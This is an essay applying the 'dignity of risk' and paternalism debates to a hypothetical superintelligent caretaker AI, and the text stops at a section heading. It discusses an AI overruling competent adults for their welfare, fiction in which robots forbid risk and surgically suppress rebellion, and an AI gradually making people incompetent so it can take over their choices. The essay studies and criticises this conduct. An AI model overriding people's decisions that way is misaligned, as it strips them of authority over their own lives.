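# Dignity of risk and superintelligent AI caretakers: where the comparison breaks down

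## What is the dignity of risk, and how does it become an argument about AI?

The dignity of risk is an idea from disability services and elder care. It holds that people under care have a claim to a share of life's ordinary risks, because a carer who removes those risks also harms their dignity and their development. The disputes it comes up in are usually small ones: whether a man with an intellectual disability may take the bus alone, say, or whether a woman of ninety who has fallen twice may go on using the stairs. But the idea also seems to bear on a much larger question, which is what would be wrong with a superintelligent AI that kept all of humanity out of danger. (A superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.)

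### Perske's article and its four grounds

The term "dignity of risk" comes from Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses a standard professional word of the time that is now offensive. Robert Perske was a former pastoral counsellor who directed an association for disabled children in Omaha, Nebraska, and the article reports on his study tour of Sweden and Denmark. Reformers in both countries were pursuing "normalization", the principle that disabled people should live as nearly as possible the way everyone else lives. Its American supporters applied the principle to housing, recreation and work. Perske wanted it to cover exposure to danger as well, which was radical because services for disabled people existed to keep them safe.

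In Stockholm, Perske visited the youth clubs of Bengt Nirje, who headed the Swedish association for disabled children. Each club had about twenty members, a mix of college students and young people with intellectual disabilities, and in four years one club had grown into 21. To become a full member, a disabled person first had to learn to get from home to the clubroom in the centre of the city. Later tasks were harder. A club might spend an evening in a part of Stockholm its members had never visited, after which they had to find their own way back by asking strangers and working out which bus to take. On a day's outing, the leaders might invent a reason to leave so that the members had to entertain themselves. The leaders chose these risks and staged some of them, so the danger Perske described was part of the care.

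The factories were more alarming. In Örebro, a 19-year-old man with Down syndrome was working a punch press ten or twelve feet high that would have crushed his hand if he had put it in the wrong place. In a nearby workshop, fifteen deaf young men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. Their foreman explained that an ordinary worker can hear when a machine is about to break, so he taught these men to watch for it instead. Perske commented that the risks were normal for industry in these countries.

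Perske also kept finding spiral staircases, which Swedes are fond of, in homes for disabled people. He acknowledged that a step on the wrong side could maim or kill, but he was struck by the contrast with the usual building rules, in Scandinavia as well as America. If a small group of disabled people wanted to live in a two-storey house, the local government might insist on an outside fire escape, special exits and special wiring, but it would require none of these if a staff member moved his own family into the same house.

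Perske doesn't separate his four reasons, but some could hold even if others fail. One is growth. People learn to deal with danger by facing it, and since nobody can promise them a safe world, a sheltered life leaves them unprepared. Another is self-respect. He thought overprotection smothers people emotionally and wears away their sense of their own dignity.

The next is standing, meaning how a person looks to others. His best example comes from an American institution, where a ten-year-old boy had wandered away in freezing weather. Two teenage residents, Ray and Elmer, asked to join the search. Their request went through official channels and was eventually approved, and they found him. The staff only then became aware of the other 75 teenagers living there, who might have gone out sooner and searched better than the staff did.

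The fourth ground is that people under care should have a fair share of the normal risks that others run, "commensurate with their functioning". The complaint about the fire escapes rests on this ground, and Perske applied it to jobs too. He wrote that redesigning an industrial task solely because a disabled worker will do it is "dehumanizing" if the worker could do the original task as well and as safely as anyone.

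The fair-share claim differs from the other three, which are about how overprotection affects a person's growth, self-respect and standing. Those effects could be measured, but Perske mostly did not measure them. He had observations from a study tour and no injury figures, and he suggests only as conjecture that the foremen's confidence helped to keep their workers safe. The fair-share claim is that a person is entitled to be treated like their neighbours, so it requires neighbours to compare them with. It depends much less on measurement, and would have some force even if the fire escape did nobody any psychological harm.

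More recent advocates have kept the idea close to its original form. In *Dignity of Risk*, Meadours and Gaventa describe it as a foundation of the self-determination movement and base it on identity, a sense of agency and learning from mistakes. James Meadours recounts how he entered the care system shortly before he turned 17, went into a workshop programme he did not really understand, later got a job in a clothes shop, and in 1992 decided to leave his group home for a place of his own. His is a single, successful case, and people for whom such a move went badly are less likely to write about it.

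A carer's duty of care is the obligation in law and professional ethics to take reasonable steps against harm that the carer could foresee. It is compatible with the dignity of risk in principle, because the duty requires only reasonable steps and Perske asked only for a "fair and prudent share" of risk; the apartments he saw had anything from intensive supervision to none. The two conflict in practice because a broken hip has a date and a cause, unlike the gradual narrowing of a person's life. A carer who worries about injuries will tend towards overprotection, which means restricting a person for their safety when the freedom, growth or standing they lose matters more than the safety they gain.

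### Paternalism and the harm principle

Philosophers have more often asked whose decision it is than how much protection is too much, and they call taking that decision away from someone paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes this will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good. An adviser who warns and then stands aside is therefore not paternalistic, because she does not interfere. A casino that bars a gambler at his own request is not paternalistic either, because he has consented, and a policeman who disarms an attacker is not because he is acting for the victim's sake.

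The policeman's justification is the harm principle. In Mill's strong version, from *On Liberty* (1859), society may coerce someone only to prevent harm to others. If an action concerns only the agent's own interests, other people may only advise, instruct, persuade or avoid him. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, starts from the weaker claim that preventing harm to others is always a relevant reason for coercion. He remarks that nearly everyone accepts this claim; the disagreement is over whether there are other good reasons. "Harm" here means a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them, so damage to which a person freely consents does not count.

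This excludes much of what a powerful AI might do from the discussion. If it stops someone from releasing a pathogen, the harm principle justifies the intervention, and the dignity of risk is no objection to it. Many cases are mixed. A ban on human driving, for example, would protect pedestrians as well as protecting drivers from themselves. Feinberg uses duelling to illustrate a subtler kind of case. If everybody would most like never to be challenged, but would still fight if they were, then a ban gives people what they want and isn't paternalistic.

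This offers defenders of liberty only limited comfort, though. Mill warned that the power to prevent crime is much easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom can be described as making some offence easier. An AI with a long enough list of possible harms to others could restrict people a great deal without ever claiming that it was for their own good.

The remaining risks, such as climbing mountains, drinking, sailing a small boat in bad weather, or choosing an unpromising career, fall mainly on the people who take them. The important distinction here is between soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are uninformed or not truly voluntary, and hard paternalism, which also overrules informed and voluntary choices.

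The standard illustration is Mill's bridge. A man is about to cross a bridge that an officer knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the officer may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. This permission depends heavily on how much the officer knows. If harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Others may then warn him but not hold him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

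Feinberg turns this into a general test of whether the choice is really the person's own. If a normally calm man who has been experimenting with drugs goes into a frenzy and picks up a butcher's knife to cut his own throat, others may stop him, because the frenzied wish is not his real choice. They may also hold someone for a while to find out whether a choice is voluntary, but they have to let the person go if it is. Feinberg thought this soft paternalism was hardly paternalism at all.

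Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a choice has to be "voluntary enough", and that the standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the harm the person might suffer. A soft paternalist can therefore end up stopping quite a lot. Arneson also thinks the principled case against hard paternalism fails. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision both override people for their own good, but to very different degrees, and he thinks it fanatical to refuse a tiny intrusion when the good at stake for the person is enormous. An argument against a protective AI that simply assumed hard paternalism is always wrong would leave his objection unanswered.

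Mill's protection covers adults of sound mind. Perske's idea is useful here because it starts with a different group. He argued that the people in the Stockholm clubs should be allowed to take some risks, even though others were always ready to doubt their decision-making capacity, meaning their ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision.

### The caretaker AI

A caretaker AI here means a superintelligent system that aims at human welfare and has the power to stop people from doing what it judges bad for them. No such system exists. The system is assumed to be benevolent, unlike the AI in the more familiar worry, which is indifferent or hostile to people.

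Jack Williamson made the argument early in fiction, in his novelette *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947). He wrote it after the Second World War and the atomic bombings, concerned that well-intentioned inventions might have disastrous long-term consequences. In the story, an inventor called Sledge, horrified by war, builds robots called humanoids and directs them "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They carry out the directive by forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Humanoids*, a volume that reprints the story with its sequel. People who find the protection hard to bear get brain surgery, which, according to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, removes the impulse to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled. Sledge himself is eventually operated on. At the end, people sit with folded hands because they have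 nothing left to do.

The humanoids are fairly easy to criticise because they consider little besides injuries, tolerate no risk, and artificially produce the contentment that might have counted in their favour. A better-designed caretaker would know that people need challenges, and would leave some mountains open to climbers. It might even arrange a few difficult evenings, as Nirje's club leaders did. It is harder to say whether anything would still be wrong with such a caretaker.

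Some writers are more open to the prospect. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wondered whether some form of "AI Nanny" might be humanity's best path forward. Growiec (2026), in *On visions of a good future for humanity*, imagines an AI that at first leaves people their freedom in the matters it cares less about and then gradually narrows it, and asks whether this change might ultimately be good for us. Perry (2023), in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, disagrees, arguing that people who dream of an aligned AI hand too much agency to the machine and assume that human values are more stable than they are.

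None of these is an argument from disability care, and no published text seems to apply the dignity of risk explicitly to a superintelligent caretaker. The nearest is probably Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, who traces the idea of machines as humanity's caregivers to E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" and compares caregiving with AI alignment, the research on getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Christian notes one awkwardness in the comparison, which is that caregiving, especially for children, often means refusing what someone asks for and physically stopping them. Other work examines paternalism in care robots and in monitoring systems for old people, but those machines look after the same people that human carers do. Anyone making the larger argument has to combine literatures that developed separately.

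### The argument by analogy

Put together, it goes roughly like this.

1. When human carers remove the ordinary risks from the lives of people in their care, they stunt those people's growth, injure their self-respect, lower them in the eyes of others and deny them the share of risk that others have.
2. These costs can be greater than the value of the injuries prevented, even when the carers mean well.
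3. A caretaker AI that removed the ordinary risks from human life would resemble such carers, and humanity would resemble the people in their care, in the respects that make premises 1 and 2 true.
4. So the AI's protection would impose the same costs on people, and these could be greater than the value of the injuries it prevented.
5. So even an AI that sincerely wanted human welfare could wrong people by protecting them too much.

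The first two premises rest on Perske's thin evidence, though few people who have spent time in an institution would find them surprising. The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. An AI that aims at welfare in a broad sense would count stunted growth and lost self-respect as harms, and so restrict people less. If it weighed harms and benefits correctly, it would by definition never overprotect anybody. The conclusion therefore requires a further claim, either that the AI might weigh them incorrectly or that it wrongs people by making that judgment for them at all. Perske's first three grounds fit the first claim better, and the second is closer to Mill.

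The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A human carer typically predicts accidents badly, works within limits of money and fatigue, and looks after someone whose capacity is diminished. None of this would be true of the caretaker AI. It would also protect everyone alike, and nobody could dismiss it. This raises the separate complaint of domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is ever used.

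Pointing out a difference does not refute an analogy, however. Some differences strengthen the conclusion. If a man whose judgment others doubt is entitled to take risks, someone whose judgment nobody doubts has an even stronger claim to take them. Other differences may weaken the conclusion. If carers were wrong to lock the door mainly because they could not tell a dangerous walk from a harmless one, the objection is weaker against a carer who can tell the difference. A difference can also remove the reason for a conclusion without making the conclusion false. The resident of the house with the special fire escape can complain that the family next door does without one. If every house in the country had to have the same fire escape, anyone who still objected would need a different reason.

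## Does it matter that the AI would oversee competent adults?

Unlike the services Perske wrote about, a caretaker AI would look after everybody, and most adults judge ordinary dangers well enough to get through life. This difference seems to strengthen the case against overprotection, since these adults must have at least as good a claim to take risks as the members of the Stockholm clubs.

That inference works for most of Perske's reasons. Competent adults also learn by facing danger, and they too feel humiliated when someone treats them as incapable. But they usually want more than a fair share of risk, because anyone who asks for a fair share has accepted that somebody else decides the shares. Nirje's club leaders chose how hard each evening would be, which seems proper, since the members were in their charge. An adult who takes a small boat out in bad weather normally thinks that the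 decision is hers, and that the coastguard may tell her the forecast and no more. So for competent adults the complaint is both stronger and different, because they object to the carer having the authority at all, however generously the carer uses it.

### Where the law draws the line

The law of England and Wales distinguishes sharply between adults who can make a decision for themselves and adults who can't. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors, carers and courts must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help him decide before they treat him as unable to, and they may not conclude that he is unable merely because he makes an unwise decision. If he does lack capacity, others may decide for him, but they must act in his best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well.

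To pass the test, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision by speech, sign language or any other means. Remembering the information for a short time can be enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a woman may be unable to decide whether to sell her house but able to decide what to have for lunch. Older law tended to treat competence as all or nothing. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticises that tradition and argues that limited guardianship gives people with intellectual disabilities more freedom while keeping the protection they need.

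A case from before the Act, *Re C* (1994), shows how willing English judges are to let patients make apparently unwise decisions. C was a 68-year-old patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He had paranoid schizophrenia and falsely believed that he had had a great international career in medicine. When his foot became gangrenous, a surgeon recommended amputation below the knee and put his chance of surviving without it at 15 per cent. C refused. More limited treatment got him through the immediate danger, but the hospital would not rule out amputating in future, so he went to court. The judge found that C understood the treatment information and had weighed it, and ordered the hospital not to amputate without his written consent. The judge's reasoning did not depend on C's survival, which doesn't prove the surgeon wrong, since patients given a 15 per cent chance sometimes survive.

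The Act also requires that the inability come from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain. For a superintelligent carer, this condition matters more than the four abilities. Someone who can't follow a pension contract because nobody taught him mathematics does not lack capacity under the Act. Neither would an ordinary adult who couldn't follow a superintelligence's reasons for forbidding a climb, because there would be nothing wrong with her brain. A caretaker AI that applied English law faithfully would therefore have to let nearly all adults make their own unwise decisions, however far its abilities exceeded theirs.

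This is a version of the threshold view of competence, on which anyone above a fixed level of ability has the full right to decide, however much more able others are. The view is appealing, but someone has to set the level. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (Den Hartogh, 2015) points out that people have the relevant abilities in degrees, while doctors and lawyers want a yes or a no. A person's level of ability is a matter of fact, but deciding how much is enough takes a normative judgment. Den Hartogh adds that if assessors required perfect understanding, few people would ever count as competent to decide anything.

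A superintelligence could presumably measure people's understanding much more accurately than a doctor can, and it would find gaps in everyone's. It could not determine from those measurements how large a gap is acceptable.

Den Hartogh also asks why anyone should presume competence. Part of the answer is practical, because nobody could investigate every decision that every person makes. An AI might manage that, so the practical reason could disappear. He thinks the more fundamental reason is that people can take each other seriously and treat each other as moral equals only if they presume competence. It is harder to know whether this reason would still apply to an AI, because it concerns how people should treat each other, and a superintelligence might not think it stands in that relation to anybody.

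### Riskier choices and higher bars

In *Deciding for Others*, the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed that the more serious the expected harm from a patient's choice, the higher the standard of capacity should be, and the more certain the assessor should be that the patient meets it. Feinberg's requirement that a choice be "voluntary enough" works similarly. *Patients' Decision-Making Competence* (Schöne-Seifert, 2017) reports that many clinicians, psychologists and bioethicists have adopted this "sliding scale", partly because it matches what doctors already do and partly because it seems to balance patients' self-determination against their wellbeing.

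*The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) describes an invented patient, Medhi, whose case shows why the idea appeals to people. Medhi has moderate dementia and has given blood for years. He knows that a needle goes into his arm and that the blood goes to other patients, but when a nurse offers him the alternative of donating plasma, he can't hold the difference in mind long enough to compare the two. He also has leukaemia and may join an early trial of an experimental drug. The trial is mainly meant to find out what the drug does to the human body, but however often people explain this, he remains convinced that it will cure him. It seems absurd to stop Medhi giving blood and reckless to let him enrol in the trial. Requiring a low level of competence for giving blood and a high one for joining the trial avoids both outcomes.

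A sliding scale of competence could be quite dangerous to ordinary adults if a caretaker AI adopted it, because a standard that rises with the stakes might eventually exceed their abilities. It doesn't at present, since ordinary adults may refuse treatment that would save their lives, and not much worse can happen to a patient than death. But doctors and judges have chosen to keep the standard within ordinary adults' abilities. Buchanan and Brock describe a range from minimal to maximal standards, and nothing in their formula guarantees that the average person can meet the maximum.

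Bromwich and Millum raise another objection to the sliding scale, their main one, which is that a riskier decision isn't necessarily a harder one. They describe a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. She understands that she needs the operation and that it will save her life. But she does not understand the choice about an extra X-ray, which requires weighing a small chance of catching a misdiagnosis against a slightly increased risk of cancer and a charge from her insurer. The decision about surgery is easier for her, but because its stakes are higher, a sliding scale could declare her incompetent to make it and competent to decide about the X-ray.

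One could answer that she is competent to accept the surgery and incompetent only to refuse it. The bioethicist Mark Wicclair objected to this asymmetry long ago, and it does sound odd, because a person who may give only one answer has little to decide. Den Hartogh thinks Wicclair's objection is correct but incomplete. An assessor grants authority over a choice, and that authority is worthless if it covers only the correct answer. But the risks may still help define the choice. A person may have the authority to choose among three options but not when a fourth, much more harmful option is added.

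The more damaging charge is that the sliding scale hides paternalism. An assessor who thinks a decision too harmful can raise the standard for competence, report that the patient fails it, and never admit to overruling her. Schöne-Seifert makes this charge in defence of a fixed standard, and *Competence and Paternalism* (DeMarco, 2002) also rejects the sliding scale. Den Hartogh agrees with the charge but concludes instead that assessors should openly weigh the harm, the importance of the decision in terms of the person's own values, how much overruling her would infringe her autonomy, and her abilities. On this view, a carer no longer has to find someone incompetent before interfering, and the sharp line between soft and hard paternalism disappears.

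This is more honest than the sliding scale, but it gives competent adults less protection than they might have hoped for. Their competence would count heavily against a caretaker AI's interference, though a large enough harm could still outweigh it. Arneson's objection to absolute bans on hard paternalism supports much the same conclusion.

Den Hartogh gives another example, in which carers tell a woman with dementia that she may no longer cook her own meals. He says they can justify this, but not *to her*, because she won't accept the explanation and will feel that they no longer recognise her as an equal. The man on Mill's unsafe bridge, by contrast, will thank the officer as soon as he hears why the officer grabbed him. A competent adult whom an AI overruled for reasons no human could follow would be closer to the woman's position than to the man's.

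### Care for people who can decide

Human carers often look after people who can decide for themselves, though the comparison has so far assumed otherwise. A man paralysed from the neck down may need somebody to wash, dress and feed him, but need no help deciding whether to go out in the snow. The ninety-year-old who has fallen twice on her stairs may have poor balance, but the falls are no evidence that her judgment is poor. James Meadours was in the care system when he decided to leave his group home. The Act forbids anyone to infer incapacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition, presumably because people are inclined to do so.

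Carers also restrict competent adults, through staff rotas, locked kitchens, insurance rules and pressure from worried relatives. Many complaints about overprotection come from adults who could pass a capacity test if they were given one. Competence doesn't separate these adults from the people a caretaker AI would oversee. The analogy is therefore closer than it first looked, and one can object to the AI on the same terms as these adults object to their carers, without having to argue that competent adults have an even stronger claim.

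The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes much further in its General Comment No. 1 (2014), which interprets the right to equal recognition before the law in the UN's disability convention. The committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights. It holds that states may not take away legal capacity because of a real or perceived deficit in mental capacity, which rules out functional tests like the one in the Mental Capacity Act. The committee objects that officials apply these tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests presume an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind.

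The committee wants states to replace substitute decisions with support for people in making their own. If nobody can discover what a person wants even after serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences, not on the older standard of his best interests. The committee also wants safeguards against undue influence that respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes", an idea similar to Perske's.

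The comment is not binding, and the United Kingdom has ratified the convention and kept the Act. Acute cases are the hardest for the committee. A delirious man who pulls out his drip has a fairly clear preference at that moment, but almost everyone would put the drip back. The committee's supporters can say that this is what he would want on the best interpretation, but then the interpreter is making some of the judgments that capacity assessors made before.

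A superintelligent carer would somewhat weaken the committee's doubts about assessment, because it might judge the inner workings of a mind quite accurately. But the committee's main claim doesn't depend on those doubts. If everybody is entitled to equal recognition before the law whatever their abilities, then no test of ability entitles an AI to take over people's decisions, wherever the pass mark is set. The committee's position also reveals a problem with the argument from competence. People who say "You may protect disabled people, but we can think for ourselves" defend only themselves, and they leave in place the ranking by ability that a superintelligence could then apply to them.

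### Wikler's farm and city

General Comment No. 1 observes that mental capacity varies with environmental and social factors. Thirty-five years earlier, the philosopher Daniel Wikler had based an argument on much the same observation and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

Daniel Wikler's 1979 paper, *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded*, starts from a puzzle. Most people think it acceptable for others to supervise, say, the contracts of people with mild intellectual disabilities, who are less able than average to foresee the consequences. But average people are less able than the gifted, so if superior ability were enough to justify supervision, the gifted could supervise everyone else. This is a problem for the relative view of competence, on which whether someone is competent depends on how their abilities compare with those of others or with the demands of their surroundings.

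The threshold view could resolve this problem, because for many tasks, ability beyond a certain point makes no relevant difference. If a person understands a tenancy agreement, a genius who reads it in half the time gains no authority over her. But as Wikler saw, society decides how complicated its agreements are. It could simplify them so that more people could manage on their own, but this would disadvantage those who benefit from the complicated ones. The threshold therefore depends partly on whose convenience society decides should count.

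Wikler returned to the problem in 2009, in a chapter on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or other technology to raise people's mental abilities. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes the central passages. Wikler writes that people with mild or even moderate intellectual disabilities often do not seem dull to themselves while they live on a farm, or at least on certain farms, but do when they move to the city. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, and in those surroundings the less able become incompetent and need protection. A humane government will leave them as much free choice as it can while keeping them from serious or irremediable harm. But he says nobody supposes they have an inalienable right to self-determination that rules out every arrangement that would disadvantage them.

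Wikler then imagines that some people enhance their minds and others don't. He asks whether those born or made smart would be entitled to take away the rights of the rest for humanitarian reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes." He ends by wondering whether ordinary people should always be suspicious of such guardians, or whether they object only because this time they would be the ones under guardianship. Hanson presents the passage as a test for paternalists, asking whether people who think their superior minds entitle them to run others' lives would accept the same treatment from their enhanced successors.

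The argument is strong because it doesn't require anyone to become less able. To illustrate how widely it could apply, suppose that a single score measures the ability to manage one's own affairs, and that scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as on an intelligence test. If the world is arranged so that people need a score of 70 to cope, the bar is two standard deviations below the mean. About 2.3 per cent of people fall below it, or about 230 in a town of 10,000.

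Suppose an enhanced majority now appears, with an average of 160 and the same spread, and arranges things by the same rule, so that anyone more than two standard deviations below the enhanced average cannot cope. The new bar is 160 − 30 = 130, which is two standard deviations above the unenhanced average, so 97.7 per cent of unenhanced people fall below it. In an unenhanced town of 10,000, about 9,770 people would now need guardians, even though their abilities have not changed.

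The share of ordinary people who fall below the bar rises fastest when the bar is near the average. Raising it from 70 to 85 would increase that share nearly sevenfold, from 2.3 per cent to 15.9 per cent, and raising it to 100 would put half of them below it.

The numbers shouldn't be given more weight than this, because the Mental Capacity Act contains no score, and two people with the same test result may cope very differently if one has had better teaching or more patient help from family. A superintelligence would also be beyond the top of the scale. If it set the threshold for competence by its own abilities, everyone would fall below it, wherever they were on the bell curve.

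### Replies for ordinary people

The most direct reply is that liberals never made rights depend on being as clever as one's neighbours. Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, argues that classical liberalism allows the competent to restrict the incompetent for their own good, but does not allow the cognitively enhanced to restrict people of normal ability. Most liberals certainly believe this, but it doesn't fully answer Wikler, who can agree that the line runs between the competent and the incompetent and still think that it moves. The man on the farm was competent, and he became incompetent in the city without losing any ability. A liberal who accepts restrictions on him there has conceded that competence depends partly on a person's surroundings. To protect everyone else from such restrictions, the liberal has to give a reason for holding the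 line at a level that ordinary people reach.

Bromwich and Millum give a reason, although they are writing about dementia care and not answering Wikler. They think competence combines two rights that usually go together but don't have to. One is the power to give permission, as when somebody consents to an injection or sells a bicycle. The other is a claim against people interfering with one's decisions for one's own good. This claim against paternalism requires more than the capacity to value things. The power to give permission requires only that capacity, because its purpose is to let people direct their lives by what they care about, so a typical eight-year-old can buy a toy and Medhi can donate his blood.

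Bromwich and Millum argue that the value of running one's own life can't support both rights. If interference were wrong only because it deprives people of something good for them, a careful paternalist would count that loss and could still step in when a person was about to do herself a greater harm. It wouldn't help her to mention the value of deciding for herself, because the paternalist "would have already factored that in". A well-designed caretaker AI would make the same calculation, so competent adults need a claim that isn't just one more benefit to weigh.

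Bromwich and Millum base this claim on the capacity to be responsible for what one does. A person who can be responsible can be blamed for harming others, and can also take responsibility for harm to herself. If she knowingly and voluntarily refuses help, she accepts the consequences, and anyone who wants to protect her should normally disregard those harms. But they accept that a relatively minor intrusion might be permissible even against a fully competent adult if it prevented a very grave harm. To be responsible, she must act voluntarily and be able to understand the relevant information, see how it applies to her, reason about it in light of her values and reach a decision. Medhi probably can't do this for the drug trial, so others may keep him out of it.

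None of these abilities depends on a comparison with anybody else. If beings of vastly superior intelligence arrived tomorrow, people would be just as responsible for their actions, and courts would presumably still send burglars to prison. This is a problem for anyone who wants to follow Wikler's argument to its conclusion. A government that took decisions away from ordinary adults because they could not be responsible for themselves would also have to stop blaming them for what they did to others, and it is hard to imagine even an enhanced majority doing that.

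Wikler's argument still has some force, because this standard depends on the decision, and a choice could be so complicated that no ordinary person could be responsible for making it. But Bromwich and Millum require a person to understand either the relevant information or, they add in a parenthesis, the implications of being ignorant of it. This lets people make many choices they don't fully understand. Passengers board aeroplanes without knowing why they stay up. A climber who hears from an AI that a route has a one in fifty chance of killing her needn't understand how it got the figure, so long as she knows what dying means and that she can't check the figure herself. She would fail the standard only if the consequences themselves were beyond human understanding, as they might be if she were offered a change to her mind that no human concept describes. Nobody knows how common such choices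 would be, but they don't include climbing, drinking or marrying the wrong person.

In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a decent liberal state in which safe genetic enhancement is available to all, but many people refuse it because they distrust the government and the scientists. After some generations, the two groups differ enormously in health and intelligence. Bognar sees no reason why they could not keep the same civil liberties and political rights, just as many countries now have large disparities in health without similar disparities in rights. He also argues that treating the refusers as incompetent, on the grounds that their refusal is irrational, would be impermissibly paternalistic and would quickly lead to coercion.

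That is reassuring, but Bognar requires that people still be able to take part in social and political life. Wikler has a different city in mind, where unenhanced people might not be able to. The comparison with AI is also weakened because nobody has had the chance to turn down becoming a superintelligence. Bognar's refusers could have had the enhancement they turned down, which is why he doubts that the state owes them compensation.

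Perhaps people could instead be helped to reach the required level of competence. *Autonomy and Enhancement* (Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) argues that autonomy depends on reasoning ability on most mainstream accounts, so improving people's reasoning would make them more autonomous. A caretaker AI concerned about human incompetence could offer to reduce it. It would have to accept refusals, though, because enhancing people without their consent would interfere with their minds, even if it was done to avoid overriding their choices.

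### Would superior minds lower people's moral status?

Wikler's conclusion does not imply that the arrival of cleverer beings would reduce ordinary humans to the position of livestock. People often defend their treatment of animals by pointing to humans' superior mental capacities, which raises the question of what a being with capacities superior to ours might conclude about us. But McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, shows that most people do not apply that defence consistently. They would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but would be appalled at doing the same to a human being whose mental capacities were no higher than the chimpanzee's. He doesn't think anyone has explained how these beliefs fit together. If capacities alone settled who may be sacrificed, some human beings would lack protection even without a superintelligence,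 and hardly anyone accepts that.

A person can lack the right to make her own decisions and still have the right not to be sacrificed. A toddler has almost no authority over her own life, but killing her is as wrong as killing her mother. Since the caretaker AI by definition aims at people's welfare, the danger is that it would treat adults like toddlers, protecting them but making their decisions for them, and it could do this without valuing them any less.

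### From an enhanced majority to an AI

Wikler was writing about people who had become cleverer than other people, but his observation about competence applies equally if a superintelligence takes their place. An adult who copes with today's banks and hospitals might be unable to deal with institutions built by something far more capable than she is.

The entitlement to build the city doesn't transfer so easily to an AI. The abler majority in Wikler's story have their own lives to lead, and they would lose something if they had to keep everything simple enough for the least able. That gives the majority a legitimate interest to weigh against the minority's. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes the same reasoning in politics. People think they are entitled to run democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand,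 so beings who could coordinate in much more sophisticated ways might think themselves entitled to introduce institutions that exclude everyone else. Douglas counts this as a possible harm to the unenhanced.

A caretaker AI has no comparable excuse. It aims at human welfare, and if every human falls below the bar for competence, there is no one above the bar to benefit from it.

The AI could reply that a complicated world is good for the people who can't follow it. This may well be true, since an incomprehensible hospital that cures cancer is better than a comprehensible one that doesn't. But the people who would gain the cure would also lose authority over their own treatment, so one would expect them to have a say in whether to accept that. Very often they don't need to give up this authority at all, because a patient can choose between a treatment that will probably work but leave her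 tired and one that is less likely to work but won't tire her, without knowing how the hospital produces either.

It also matters who determines how hard ordinary decisions are. An AI that wrote the contracts, designed the machines and ran the hospitals would do this, and would then judge whether people could manage those decisions. It could make people incompetent without intending to. Suppose it improves the pension system every year, and each improvement makes the system slightly more efficient and slightly harder to understand. After thirty years no human can choose a pension sensibly, even if people have lost no skill through lack of practice, so the AI takes over the choice. Every change did people some good, and the AI is right that they can't manage the choice, but its own changes caused the incompetence that it uses to justify taking over.

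The Mental Capacity Act suggests how a better caretaker might behave. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him have failed, and what is practicable depends on the helper. A tired doctor with ten minutes can explain only so much. A superintelligence could explain a pension in a thousand ways until it found one that worked, or redesign the pension. By this standard, its abilities would increase the number of competent people, because help would fail less often, and Medhi might manage a comparison that he can't make now. But something that can explain anything can probably also persuade people of anything, so the safeguards against undue influence that the UN committee asks for would be badly needed. Wikler's city made people incompetent because its builders did not want to pay for keeping them competent, but a superintelligent caretaker that wanted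 people's good would need some other reason for not trying to help them decide.

Wikler's argument doesn't apply to many risks, because nobody sets their difficulty. A mountain doesn't become steeper when an AI cleverer than the climber arrives, and an adult who was competent to decide about climbing it last year is still competent this year. The argument threatens people's authority over pensions, contracts and medical treatment much more than their authority over the sports and foolish risks that people usually have in mind when they object to an overprotective machine. Buses and punch presses fall in between, since people build them and could make them harder or easier to use.

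If Wikler is right and the AI may treat ordinary adults as people who cannot manage alone, they would be in roughly the position of the club members in Stockholm, whose claim to a share of risk never depended on proving their competence. Ordinary adults could still make that claim, but it is weaker than the one they have now. Perske wanted each person's risks to be "commensurate with their functioning", and the AI would be measuring their functioning in surroundings it had designed.

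## What changes if the carer can predict outcomes far better than we can?

One of the oldest reasons for letting people run their own lives is that they know more about those lives than anyone who might want to stop them. This has little to do with competence, since a climber who is competent to decide whether to climb a mountain can still be wrong about the weather on it. This reason is easy to accept when carers are human, because they are usually poor at predicting accidents. It looks much less secure when the carer is a superintelligence that knows when a storm will arrive.

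### Mill's argument from knowledge

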